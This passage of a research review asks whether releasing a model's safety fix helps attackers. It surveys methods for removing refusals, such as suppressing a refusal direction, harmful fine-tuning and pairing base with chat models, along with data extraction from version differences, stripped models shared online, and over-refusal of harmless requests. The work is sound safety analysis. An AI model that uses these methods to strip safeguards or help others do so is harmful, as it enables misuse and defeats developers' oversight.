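Some more recent work is consistent with this. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that when researchers carried a safety update from one language to others, a few patterns of change in the weights made up most of the update. *LSSF* (2026), which describes a method for restoring lost safety, also treats safety as a compact component of the weights, but one that is denser in some parts of the model than in others.

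A compact component could still do other jobs besides safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. For five Llama and Qwen models, they calculated how general alignment training or dedicated safety training had changed the weights, and extracted the strongest patterns in the change. They then trained the models further, either on maths problems or on harmful answers. Both kinds of training involved the patterns to about the same degree, whereas the harmful training should have involved them more if they were specific to safety. Changes along these patterns also had an unusually large effect, making the maths training more useful and the harmful training more harmful.

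Next, the researchers trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers and tried to filter out the harm. In the largest Qwen model, the mixture raised maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Filtering reduced both accuracy and harmfulness. Harm and maths were no easier to separate in the models' internal activity, since the activity for one set of harmful requests sometimes had less in common with that for another harmful set than with that for a set of maths problems.

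The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues found that safety depends on a small number of neurons, many of which also matter for helpfulness. When they set the shared neurons in safety-trained models to match those in a model trained for helpfulness, the safety-trained models became more helpful and less safe. So a small set of neurons can be enough to restore safety even if those neurons also affect helpfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues rule out only a clean linear split, in which simple filtering could remove safety and leave the rest. More complicated kinds of separation might exist. Chen and colleagues used a light form of fine-tuning that only turns neurons up or down, and they don't know whether ordinary training, which can change every weight, would give the same result.

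Chen and colleagues showed that the safety neurons matter, but not how they work. The top neurons promote food-related words, conjunctions and closing brackets, none of which are recognisably about safety. Refusal, which is only one part of safety, may be simpler, since a single pattern of activity called the refusal direction largely governs it. But researchers can find that pattern without comparing two versions of the model.

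### Which two versions to compare

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) treat safety as the weights of a safety-trained model minus those of the same model without that training. They wanted to restore safety to models that had lost it through fine-tuning. They note that common training methods teach helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference between a base model and its chat version contains both.

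Another difference is that chat models receive text wrapped in formatting that marks whose turn it is, while base models receive plain text. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, found that this mismatch inflated the apparent number of separate patterns in the change between the models by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9 across three model families. After correction, the change was compact, but ordinary differences, such as the one between English and French, were nearly as compact, so compactness alone doesn't show that a change concerns safety.

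A published safety fix gives the public a better pair of versions to compare than a base model and its chat version. The old and new versions can both already chat, and they use the same formatting. If the developer changed nothing else, the difference between them contains the safety work and its side effects, rather than everything chat training changed. Comparing them still wouldn't separate safety from helpfulness inside the model, because a change meant only to add refusals may work through neurons involved in both.

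### A narrow fix and a broad retraining

None of the studies that analyzed differences between model versions used a developer's published safety fix as a test case, so applying their findings to such a fix requires some inference.

A developer might fine-tune a chat model on a few thousand refusals of harmful requests disguised as medical case histories and publish the result straight away. The training would be narrow, recent and not mixed with other data, the conditions in which Minder and colleagues' method worked best. Someone comparing the versions could probably work out that the fix had something to do with medicine, though most of their experiments trained models on long documents or detailed advice about one subject, and a refusal is a short stock reply that may reveal much less about its subject.

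An attacker who gets "medicine" from the comparison still has to find a request that works, and the evidence suggests this is hard. Goel and colleagues' adapter recovered no secret codes, and Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never mentioned the ciphers. Jailbreaks may be easier to recover than random digits, since they are usually made of ordinary language. The attacker would still have to write candidates and try them on the old version, though the comparison would give them a better place to start.

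The same fix would probably be easier to interpret if the developer published it as an adapter, because Goel et al. and Yoshida et al. designed their methods mainly for adapters.

A broad retraining should reveal much less about any one weakness. Microsoft's revision of R1 used roughly three other examples for every safety example, a higher proportion than Kocher and colleagues tried, and the safety examples presumably covered many kinds of harm. But the other examples dealt with topics on which people had reported bias, rather than being random web pages, so comparing the two versions might show those topics clearly and the safety work hardly at all.

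The order of training probably matters too. A developer might retrain a model broadly and then add one narrow fix just before release. That fix might well stand out from the rest of the update, since Minder and colleagues could still tell what a narrow final stage was about when the difference also included all of chat training. Mixing the same examples into the main retraining would make them harder to find, although Diff Mining still identified the subject when ordinary documents outnumbered the fine-tuning documents two to one.

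## What an attacker gains from holding both versions

Researchers have also used the difference between two versions of a model to extract text from its training data or to get harmful answers. This is the most direct evidence on whether a safety fix helps attackers. But anyone with both versions already has the old one, so a successful attack counts against the fix only if it works better than an attack using the old version alone.

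### Text added between versions

The earliest work on this was about privacy. Companies that make phone keyboards retrain their word-suggestion models on newer text, which can include what users have typed. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) asked whether someone with the models from before and after an update could work out what text the company had added.

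Researchers trained a small language model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it on the same comments plus 940 messages from a newsgroup about Middle East politics. The sentence "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. Starting from the word "Turkey", a search that used both versions of the model ranked this sentence second. The same search using only the new version didn't rank it in the top 10,000, and the researchers had to supply "Turkey searched an" before it reached the top 100.

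Rarer sentences were harder to recover. "Israel allows freedom of religion" appeared three times in the newsgroup, and it ranked first only when the researchers supplied every word but the last. Learning the general subject of the new text was much easier and required no prior knowledge. After an update with messages from a hockey newsgroup, the search returned phrases such as "National Hockey League champions". Some of the phrases it found in these tests appeared nowhere in the added messages but still revealed what people had been discussing.

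Mixing in more ordinary text hardly helped when the researchers retrained the model from scratch. But when they trained on the private text first, then on more ordinary text, and released only the final model, their measure of how exposed a planted phrase was fell by more than 90%. This fits the evidence that a narrow last stage of training is the easiest to read.

Using both versions worked clearly better than using the new version alone, which is the fair comparison because the old version never saw the added text. If the same method worked on a safety fix, the added text would be harmful requests and the refusals the developer wanted. An attacker who recovered the requests could try them on any product still running the old version. Of the published results, this one is the closest to patch diffing.

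There are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over fully to safety training. The keyboard-style models learned to predict every word of the added text, while chat models often learn only the replies, so the requests might leave little trace, as in Shenoy and colleagues' cipher experiment. The keyboard-style models were also tiny by today's standards, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did not test safety training.

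### Text removed between versions

Unlearning reverses the situation, since only the old version was trained on the unwanted text. The most thorough kind, exact unlearning, means retraining the model without that text. Researchers have widely regarded it as the gold standard, because a model can't leak something it never learned. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that exact unlearning can still make a leak worse if the attacker kept the old version.

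They fine-tuned two small models, Phi-1.5 and a seven-billion-weight Llama 2, on several collections of text. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting models with a tenth of the text left out. The attacker received the first half of each missing passage and had to produce the second half word for word. The invented author biographies were written as questions and answers, so for those the attacker received the question. The table gives the share of passages recovered exactly.

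| Removed text | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

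Using both versions recovered more text than using the old version alone every time, which makes this the clearest demonstration that publishing a later version can leak information. The gain varies a lot. Adding the new version nearly tripled the recovery of biology text with Phi-1.5, but raised the recovery of news articles with Llama 2 by only about a seventh.

The biology text came from WMDP, a benchmark that researchers use to test whether a model has hazardous knowledge, but the passages were from ordinary general biology papers, which WMDP supplies as an example of what a model should keep. The rise from 6.9% to 19.2% is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Wu and colleagues measured how well an attacker could recover deleted wording, and nobody in the experiment recovered anything dangerous.

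The assumption that an attacker already has half of each passage is fair for some privacy attacks, because a person's name, date of birth and date of a clinic visit may be easy to find. When Wu and colleagues tested this with invented patient records, exact recovery rose from 14% with the old version to 21% with both. The assumption makes less sense for hazardous knowledge, because someone who already has the first half of a published paper can probably get the second half without a language model.

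The gain also shrank as the old version memorised more of the text. This is expected, because the new version can add little when the old one can already recite a passage. Having both versions helped most when the old one had partly memorised the text.

Developers of large models are unlikely to use exact unlearning, because they would have to repeat so much expensive training. Cheaper methods, called approximate unlearning, alter the existing model instead. Wu and colleagues tried six of them on the author biographies with Phi-1.5. Having both versions raised exact recovery from 7.0% to between 7.3% and 9.0%, compared with 12.0% after exact unlearning. They attribute the smaller gain to damage that the cheaper methods did to the rest of the model, which obscured the difference between the versions. The method that did the least damage also helped the attacker most, so better approximate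 unlearning may leak more.

This attack was difficult to defend against. Adding unrelated text, ten times the amount removed, reduced recovery only slightly. Adding random noise during training could eliminate most of the attacker's gain, but enough noise to do so also made the model nearly useless for the text it was supposed to remember.

Other privacy research also suggests that holding both versions helps an attacker. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists access to both the trained and the unlearned model as a recognised source of extra leakage. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for image data, an attacker with both models reconstructed the removed examples better than one with only the original. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned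 Models* (2026) considers an attacker who never had the original, can only send questions to the unlearned model, and wants to find out who or what was unlearned.

When an attacker holds both versions, the people with the most to lose are those whose data a developer deleted at their request. A private attacker who wants help making a toxin needs a model that is competent in the subject rather than the exact wording of a deleted paper, and the old version is still as competent as it ever was.

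### Harmful answers from a pair of models

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a safety-trained model could help someone get harmful answers. The researchers paired four open-weight models of about seven billion weights with later, safety-trained versions of the same models. When they used both versions in a pair together to answer requests, without training either any further, they got more harmful answers than the earlier version gave alone.

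Unusually for this subject, the study has the right controls, which use only the earlier version. One instructed it to behave maliciously, and a stronger one got more harmful answers out of it. The researchers sent 1,200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and two automatic graders flagged harmful answers. The table shows the percentage flagged. Its last two columns average the study's separate figures for harmful requests.

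| Earlier and later version | Earlier version, instructed | Earlier version, strongest method | Both versions | Harmful requests: earlier version, strongest method | Harmful requests: both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 and Vicuna | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 | 38.4 | 45.8 |
| Mistral and Mistral Instruct | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 | 29.9 | 38.1 |
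| Alpaca and Beaver | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 62.2 |

For Llama 2, the base and chat versions together gave harmful answers 37.0% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the strongest method without the chat version and 21.3% for the instructed base model. The chat version alone, with a malicious instruction, gave harmful answers only 2.1% of the time. So an attacker gained something from adding the chat version, but more from having the base model.

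The headline averages also overstate what an attacker gains, because half the requests were harmless and an attacker has little use for a model that gives abusive answers to ordinary questions. On harmful requests alone, the attack using both versions beat the strongest method that didn't use the later version by three to eight percentage points.

The difference is clearest for Alpaca and Beaver, the pair that most resembles a safety fix. Beaver is a safety-trained version of Alpaca, which could already follow instructions. The pair's overall lead was about ten points, but its lead on harmful requests was only about three (62.2% against 59.0%). Nearly all of the overall lead came from harmful answers to harmless requests. Even this pair is an imperfect stand-in for a fix, because Alpaca had no safety training to improve on.

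The study may understate how effective the attack is. Zhou and colleagues made little effort to tune it, and they say it worked consistently on models with up to 70 billion weights. But the graders looked for harm, and an answer can be harmful without being accurate or useful, so a vile rant could count the same as a working set of instructions.

One experiment partly supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that safety alignment "may backfire". The researchers gave a series of models increasing amounts of safety training and paired each with the same starting model. As the later version became safer, the pair's answers generally became more harmful, and for most of the range they were more harmful than those of a model trained directly to be harmful. This pattern did not hold with the heaviest safety training, where the pair's answers became short and direct harmful training worked much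 better.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people should reconsider open release even for safety-trained models. Their results make a better case against releasing the base model alongside the chat model, since the attack needs both and relies mostly on the base model.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, which have far more elaborate training, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains. Researchers have also used the same kind of pair for defence. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compares the base and safety-trained versions of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to make the safety-trained one follow its safety training further into an answer.

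### Undoing a published safety change

*Watch the Weights*, the study of weight differences mentioned earlier, comes closer to testing real safety fixes. It compares three models that other researchers had altered and published against the models they came from. One was a Zephyr model whose makers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer attacks. Another had training meant to stop it producing harmful content, and the third had supposedly lost its knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

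The researchers used the comparison to restore the Zephyr model to 77% of its original score on the WMDP biology questions and 39% on the computer-attack questions. For the model trained against harmful content, harmful requests succeeded 82.1% of the time, up from 9.6%, although this also relied on changing the requests. The Harry Potter model was the most resistant, and *Watch the Weights* suggests that its training had edited the knowledge more deeply.

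The jump from 9.6% to 82.1% looks like strong evidence that comparing the two versions can defeat a safety fix, but it is weaker evidence that the fix helped an attacker. A private attacker who wanted the biology knowledge that the fix removed could have used the original Zephyr model, which had all of it. Earlier researchers had also restored about as much of the Zephyr model's knowledge using labelled examples, so comparing the versions only meant that the attacker didn't have to prepare those examples.

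Comparing the two versions would matter more to an attacker who has both if the update also made the model more capable, and if using the comparison removed the safeguard more effectively than the best attack that uses only the new version.

These experiments are irrelevant to the product attacker. They restored what a later version had lost, whereas someone attacking the bank's assistant wants to find a weakness in the earlier version.

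A published fix can also help an attacker defeat it. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) found that an attacker with a copy of a tool for restoring safety to fine-tuned models could prepare a model on which the tool's correction had no effect.

### Recovering a version nobody published

Keeping the unsafe original private doesn't always prevent these attacks, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct it. Developers often fine-tune one model in several ways, for instance for chat and for programming. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed that with enough of the resulting models, they could calculate the weights of the shared original almost exactly.

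Five fine-tuned models were enough to reconstruct the original model for an image classifier and for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion models came from an online marketplace where people share their own variants, so the releases need not all come from one developer. For the language model Mistral-7B, the researchers used either 12 models that had learned to chat from examples or eight that had been trained further to favour better answers over worse ones. The reconstructed model gave answers very similar to the original's, which means the researchers had largely undone the later training. Averaging the fine-tuned models' weights did far worse.

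In this case the attacker starts without the old version, so everything they recover is a gain. But the method needs several models with the same origin, so one safety fix and its predecessor would not be enough. It also works only if the models' makers used a light form of fine-tuning that merges a small adapter into the weights. Horwitz and colleagues did not try it on models whose makers had adjusted all the weights freely, which they expect to be the hardest case.

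In 2024 they knew of no developer that had published a family of models in a way that would expose a private original. They also knew of no defence, and a developer that made this mistake couldn't take the models back. The danger applies to a company that plans to keep its original secret, but not to a model like DeepSeek's R1, whose original weights anyone can already download.

### The missing experiment

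None of these experiments used two successive safety releases of the same chat model, and nobody appears to have published one that did.

The pairs that researchers have tested differ from successive releases. Zhou and colleagues' attackers started with a base model, which had not been trained to refuse and so already complied fairly readily with harmful requests. In successive releases, both versions refuse most such requests and the old one refuses fewer, so an attacker has less to exploit. But the difference between the two versions would contain less unrelated material, which might make it easier to use.

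Unlearning is also a poor substitute for a safety fix. It removes particular text that an attacker could try to recover, whereas a fix that teaches a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. The examples added in a safety fix are closer to what Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied, but nobody seems to have tried to recover such examples from a modern chat model.

Researchers do compare successive releases for other purposes. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested automated attacks on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The attacks succeeded about 21% of the time on the first generation, 19% on the second, 33–35% on the third and 8–15% on the fourth. For requests involving misinformation, the success rate rose from 17% on the second generation to 80% on the third, so an attacker can't assume that the older version is easier to attack.

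The study also tested attacks developed against one generation on the others. This shows whether an attack works on other generations, but not whether having two generations helps someone find it. The generations also aren't safety fixes, since they range from 7 billion to 31 billion weights and differ in much more than their refusals.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Several teams would get the same time and budget to find jailbreaks for a product that still uses the old version. Some would have the old version and the published research, and others would also have the new version. Any difference in their success would show how much comparing the two versions helps. Another group could have the old version and the developer's explanation of the fix, which would show whether the explanation helps attackers more than the new weights do.

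Arif and colleagues have already made fixes that would suit such a test. They built separate patches for toxic language, bias and harmful requests, so the people running the test would know in advance what teams should find by comparing the versions before and after each patch. The old version would also need to be hard to jailbreak, since otherwise every team would succeed quickly with or without the new version.

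## How easily safety training comes off without an earlier version

An attacker who has only the latest version of an open-weight model can usually remove most of its refusals cheaply. This is the baseline for private attackers, who run the model themselves. The more they can do with one version, the less they can gain from comparing it with another. Product attackers can't change the weights of the model behind a product such as a bank's assistant, so their baseline is still how easily they can find a jailbreak.

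Researchers have removed refusals mainly by suppressing a pattern in the model's internal activity or by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers.

### The refusal direction

A model's internal activity at each step is a list of numbers. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open-weight model, the list has 2,048 numbers, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of changes to the numbers, such as the first rising a little while the second falls a lot. The refusal direction is the combination that largely governs whether the model refuses a request.

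Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They compared each model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, and in every model they found a single direction that controlled refusal. When the researchers strengthened this direction, the models refused harmless requests too. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The models had originally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far fewer when the researchers suppressed the direction.

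The researchers could also make the change permanent by editing the weights, with no further training and no examples of harmful answers. On a standard set of 159 harmful tasks, the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers about four-fifths of the time, up from less than a tenth. The edited Llama 2 models did so only 4% to 23% of the time with their default safety instructions, but 61% to 80% of the time without them. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a private attacker, who decides what instructions the model gets.

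*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeated the test on four models and found a similar result. The models refused 92% to 99% of harmful requests normally, but only 2% to 6% with the direction suppressed. Suppressing a random direction did not change how often they refused.

All of this needs only one version of a model, because it compares two kinds of request rather than two sets of weights.

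### Refusals of different kinds

A single direction is too simple a description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons. Some were for hate speech or help with crimes. Others were too vague to answer or asked for things the model couldn't do, and one set sounded dangerous but was harmless.

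In a Gemma 2 model with nine billion weights, each set had its own direction. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, pairs of directions typically scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

Strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests, harmful or not. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Suppressing a direction was more selective. When the researchers suppressed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, impossible or otherwise unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues conclude that those refusals depend partly on other components.

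This is an important scientific correction, but it gives developers little reassurance. The refusals that survived, such as asking for missing details, don't keep an attacker from building a weapon. Suppressing a direction that reflected all 11 sets also weakened refusals of every kind.

### Whether a direction carries over to a new version

If an old version's refusal direction still works in the fixed version, an attacker who already knows that direction can use it to remove the fixed version's refusals without studying that version.

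In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well refusal directions transfer between related models. They took a direction from each of three models: the base version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, Meta's chat version, and a model that another team had fine-tuned from the same base. They then tried each direction on Meta's chat version, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

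| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after suppressing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No change made | 98% | 0% |
| Meta's chat version itself | 1% | 100% |
| The other team's fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction was nearly useless for removing refusals, and base-model directions also worked poorly on the chat versions of a small Qwen model and a Gemma 2 model. The other fine-tuned model's direction removed well over half of the refusals, even though a different team had trained that model on different data. These figures count an answer as a refusal if it opens with a phrase such as "I can't", so they don't measure whether the other answers were useful.

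Refusal was unusual in transferring so badly from the base model to the chat model. A direction that tracks whether the model treats a statement as true transferred almost perfectly, and the two models stored facts in nearly the same places. Chat training therefore seems to change how a model refuses much more than where it stores facts, which helps explain why models that lose their refusals retain their factual knowledge.

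A safety fix and its predecessor should be more alike than the models in that test. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It examined five versions of OLMo 2 1B that the developer published from successive stages of training. The base version refused almost nothing. The first fine-tuned version had a working refusal direction, and the directions in later versions stayed closely aligned with it and with one another. Labunets measured how similar the directions were, which is weaker evidence than using one version's direction to remove refusals from another.

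Suppressing the direction removed fewer refusals from that first fine-tuned version than from the later ones, so more training evidently doesn't always make refusals harder to remove. Du and colleagues found similar resistance in the other team's model, where suppressing that model's own direction cut refusals only from 99% to 79%.

The training method matters too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models of eight or nine billion weights to refuse harmful requests. One trained the model to imitate good answers, another to imitate answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and the third to prefer good answers to bad ones. Each method produced a different refusal direction, and in all three models the reasoning method's was the least like the others.

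A small fix made with the developer's usual method would therefore probably leave the refusal direction close to where it was, while retraining with a new method could move it a long way. If the old direction stops working, an attacker can search the updated model for the new one, which takes little compute. Moving the direction protects the model only if the new one is also harder to find or controls less of the model's behaviour.

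### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the older way to remove refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) recount that researchers had already undone the safety training of chat models in 2023 with a few harmful examples and at negligible cost. Some models became less safe even when the examples were harmless, so a deployer such as a bank risks weakening a model's refusals unintentionally when it fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations.

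Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion weights on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Each training step adjusted the weights using a batch of these examples. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The researchers' explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama 2's chat version began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. But when the researchers started its answer with the opening words of a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do the thing. A model therefore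 has to learn little more than how to begin a refusal to appear safe, because it will usually continue one that has been started.

Safety training seems to take this shortcut. The researchers compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models and found that the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer differed far more than those of later tokens. This left the rest of the answer largely unprotected. When the chat versions were given the first few tokens of a harmful answer, their chance of continuing with harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%. Harmful fine-tuning also changed the first few tokens most, so a handful of steps was enough to undo the effect of safety training.

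The finding also makes it more likely that comparing two versions of a model would mainly reveal a stock opening phrase, not the requests the developer was worried about.

### What a stripped model can still do

A model that agrees to every request is not much help to an attacker if its answers are wrong. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) measured models' willingness to comply separately from their knowledge. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights.

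The measure of knowledge was accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The measure of willingness was the share of openly dangerous requests that a model complied with. Multiplying the two gives a rough score for how much dangerous help the model would provide. A model that got 80% of the questions right and complied with 90% of the requests would score 0.72. The safety gap is a model's score with its safeguards removed minus its score with them intact.

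Removing the safeguards hardly changed the Llama models' accuracy on biology, which rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. But it raised the share of dangerous requests they complied with from typically under 5% to up to 95%. One set of fine-tuning examples the researchers used to remove the safeguards contained only 51 requests and answers.

The gap widened with size in both families. Larger models contain more knowledge, and their refusals were about as easy to remove as those of smaller models. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only the safeguarded version would see almost no sign that the larger model was more dangerous to release.

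Fine-tuning made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions somewhat worse. Another AI model typically rated them 10 to 30 percentage points below the original models' answers, though the drop was smaller for large models. Suppressing the refusal direction made no material difference to quality. The researchers could not try that method on the 405-billion-weight model, so the result for that model comes from fine-tuning alone.

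The score exaggerates how useful a weak model is. Each WMDP question has four answers, so a model that knew nothing and agreed to everything would still score about 0.25. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous project. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at WMDP's harmless ones. The evidence that the knowledge survives doesn't depend on the multiplication, though, and is more worrying for developers who rely on refusals.

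Removing a model's refusals can't give it knowledge that the developer kept out of its training text, as OpenAI did with much hazardous biology for gpt-oss. An attacker would have to teach the model that knowledge.

### Stripped models in circulation

By 2026, a private attacker often didn't need to remove a model's safeguards, because someone else had already done it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Many were still there in November.

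The figure counts uploads, and several uploads may be variants of the same original. It relies on the uploaders' labels and doesn't show how many people downloaded the models or what they did with them. It also leaves out copies on private systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that nobody can monitor those copies.

Some of the stripped models available online are recent and capable. Stokel-Walker found several stripped versions of GLM-5.3, and the uploader of one claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. In one set of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its safety restrictions.

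Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Other models with similar marketing stayed up, and the company did not answer questions about why. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only makes a model answer questions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves but objected to distributing the modified models to everyone.

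Woodward's distinction matters for the baseline because Arditi and colleagues' method is easy for someone who knows how to work with a model's internals, and most people don't. Downloading a model whose safety training has already been removed avoids that barrier. It also removes much of the reason to compare versions, since an attacker who couldn't remove the training unaided could hardly learn how from billions of changed weights.

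Companies have begun to sell models with their safety training removed. In September 2026, the Taiwanese news outlet Sun Media reported that a startup had launched a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals, within about a month of the original's release. The startup advertised it for offensive cybersecurity work and for testing other AI systems, and claimed the modified model kept the original's reasoning and programming skills. It said its models still wouldn't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, warned of a grey market in jailbroken models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were commercialising dangerous capabilities without oversight.

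The startup's speed suggests that if Zhipu AI published a safer and more capable GLM-5.3, somebody would probably offer a version without the refusals within weeks, whether or not anyone had compared GLM-5.3 with the earlier version.

### If safeguards become harder to remove

The safety training that developers use now is easy to remove, but better training could change that. An attacker with only the new version might then fail to remove it, and an older version could become useful.

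Developers might make refusal training harder to remove by varying how their example refusals begin. Labunets argues that when nearly all of the examples start with the same words, training keeps pushing the model's activity the same way, which concentrates refusal in one direction. The variety of openings can be measured as one divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. This is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common.

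To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different openings for the refusals. Suppressing a single direction had less effect the more openings there were. The experiment used one small model and did not cover an attacker who suppresses several directions at once. Labunets thinks variety alone is unlikely to be a complete defence.

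Developers could also train a model to have several refusal directions that each work separately. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gave three Llama and Gemma models four to six such directions each. Any one of a model's directions could make it refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. The extra directions should help if an attacker finds only one, but they would help much less if the attacker found them all or used fine-tuning instead.

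Training can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are requests written to get round refusals, without making its safety training harder to remove. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded 59% of the time against the Gemma base model, 44% after training by imitation, 39% after training with reasoning and 3% after training on preferences. The preference-trained model also refused 32% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 0.8% for the model trained with reasoning. None of the three methods spread refusal across many parts of the model while also preserving its general abilities and leaving its behaviour easy to correct.

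Better resistance to jailbreaks would make a fix more useful to product attackers, even if private attackers could still strip the weights at home.

If safeguards also became much harder to remove, private attackers might find an older version useful too, as Zhou and colleagues' two-version attack suggests. But for now, an attacker who wants a capable model without refusals can usually remove the new version's safeguards directly or download a copy from someone who already has.

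## Safeguards built to survive tampering

How much a private attacker could gain from an older version of a model depends on what it costs to strip the newest one. Suppose an attacker with only the new version can remove its refusals for $50. Comparing it with the old version can't save them more than $50. If the job cost $500,000 instead, a comparison that halved the work would be worth $250,000. (These figures are invented.)

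Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Researchers often measure it by counting the training steps an attacker needs before the model behaves harmfully. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. The inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples or more. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, the best lasted several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

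### Training against a simulated attacker

Most of this research tries to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Some defences aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn the behaviour but make it lose its general abilities in the process, so it complies with harmful requests but is useless to the attacker.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is a well-known attempt to block the learning. During training, the developer repeatedly runs a short simulated attack on the model, measures how harmful the attacked copy is, and adjusts the original weights so that the copy would still tend to refuse.

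SEAM is designed to make the attack damage the model. For any set of examples, there is a direction in which small changes to the weights improve the model's answers fastest. A developer using SEAM trains the model so that this direction for harmful examples points away from the one for ordinary examples. Each change that improves harmful answers should then make the model worse at other tasks.

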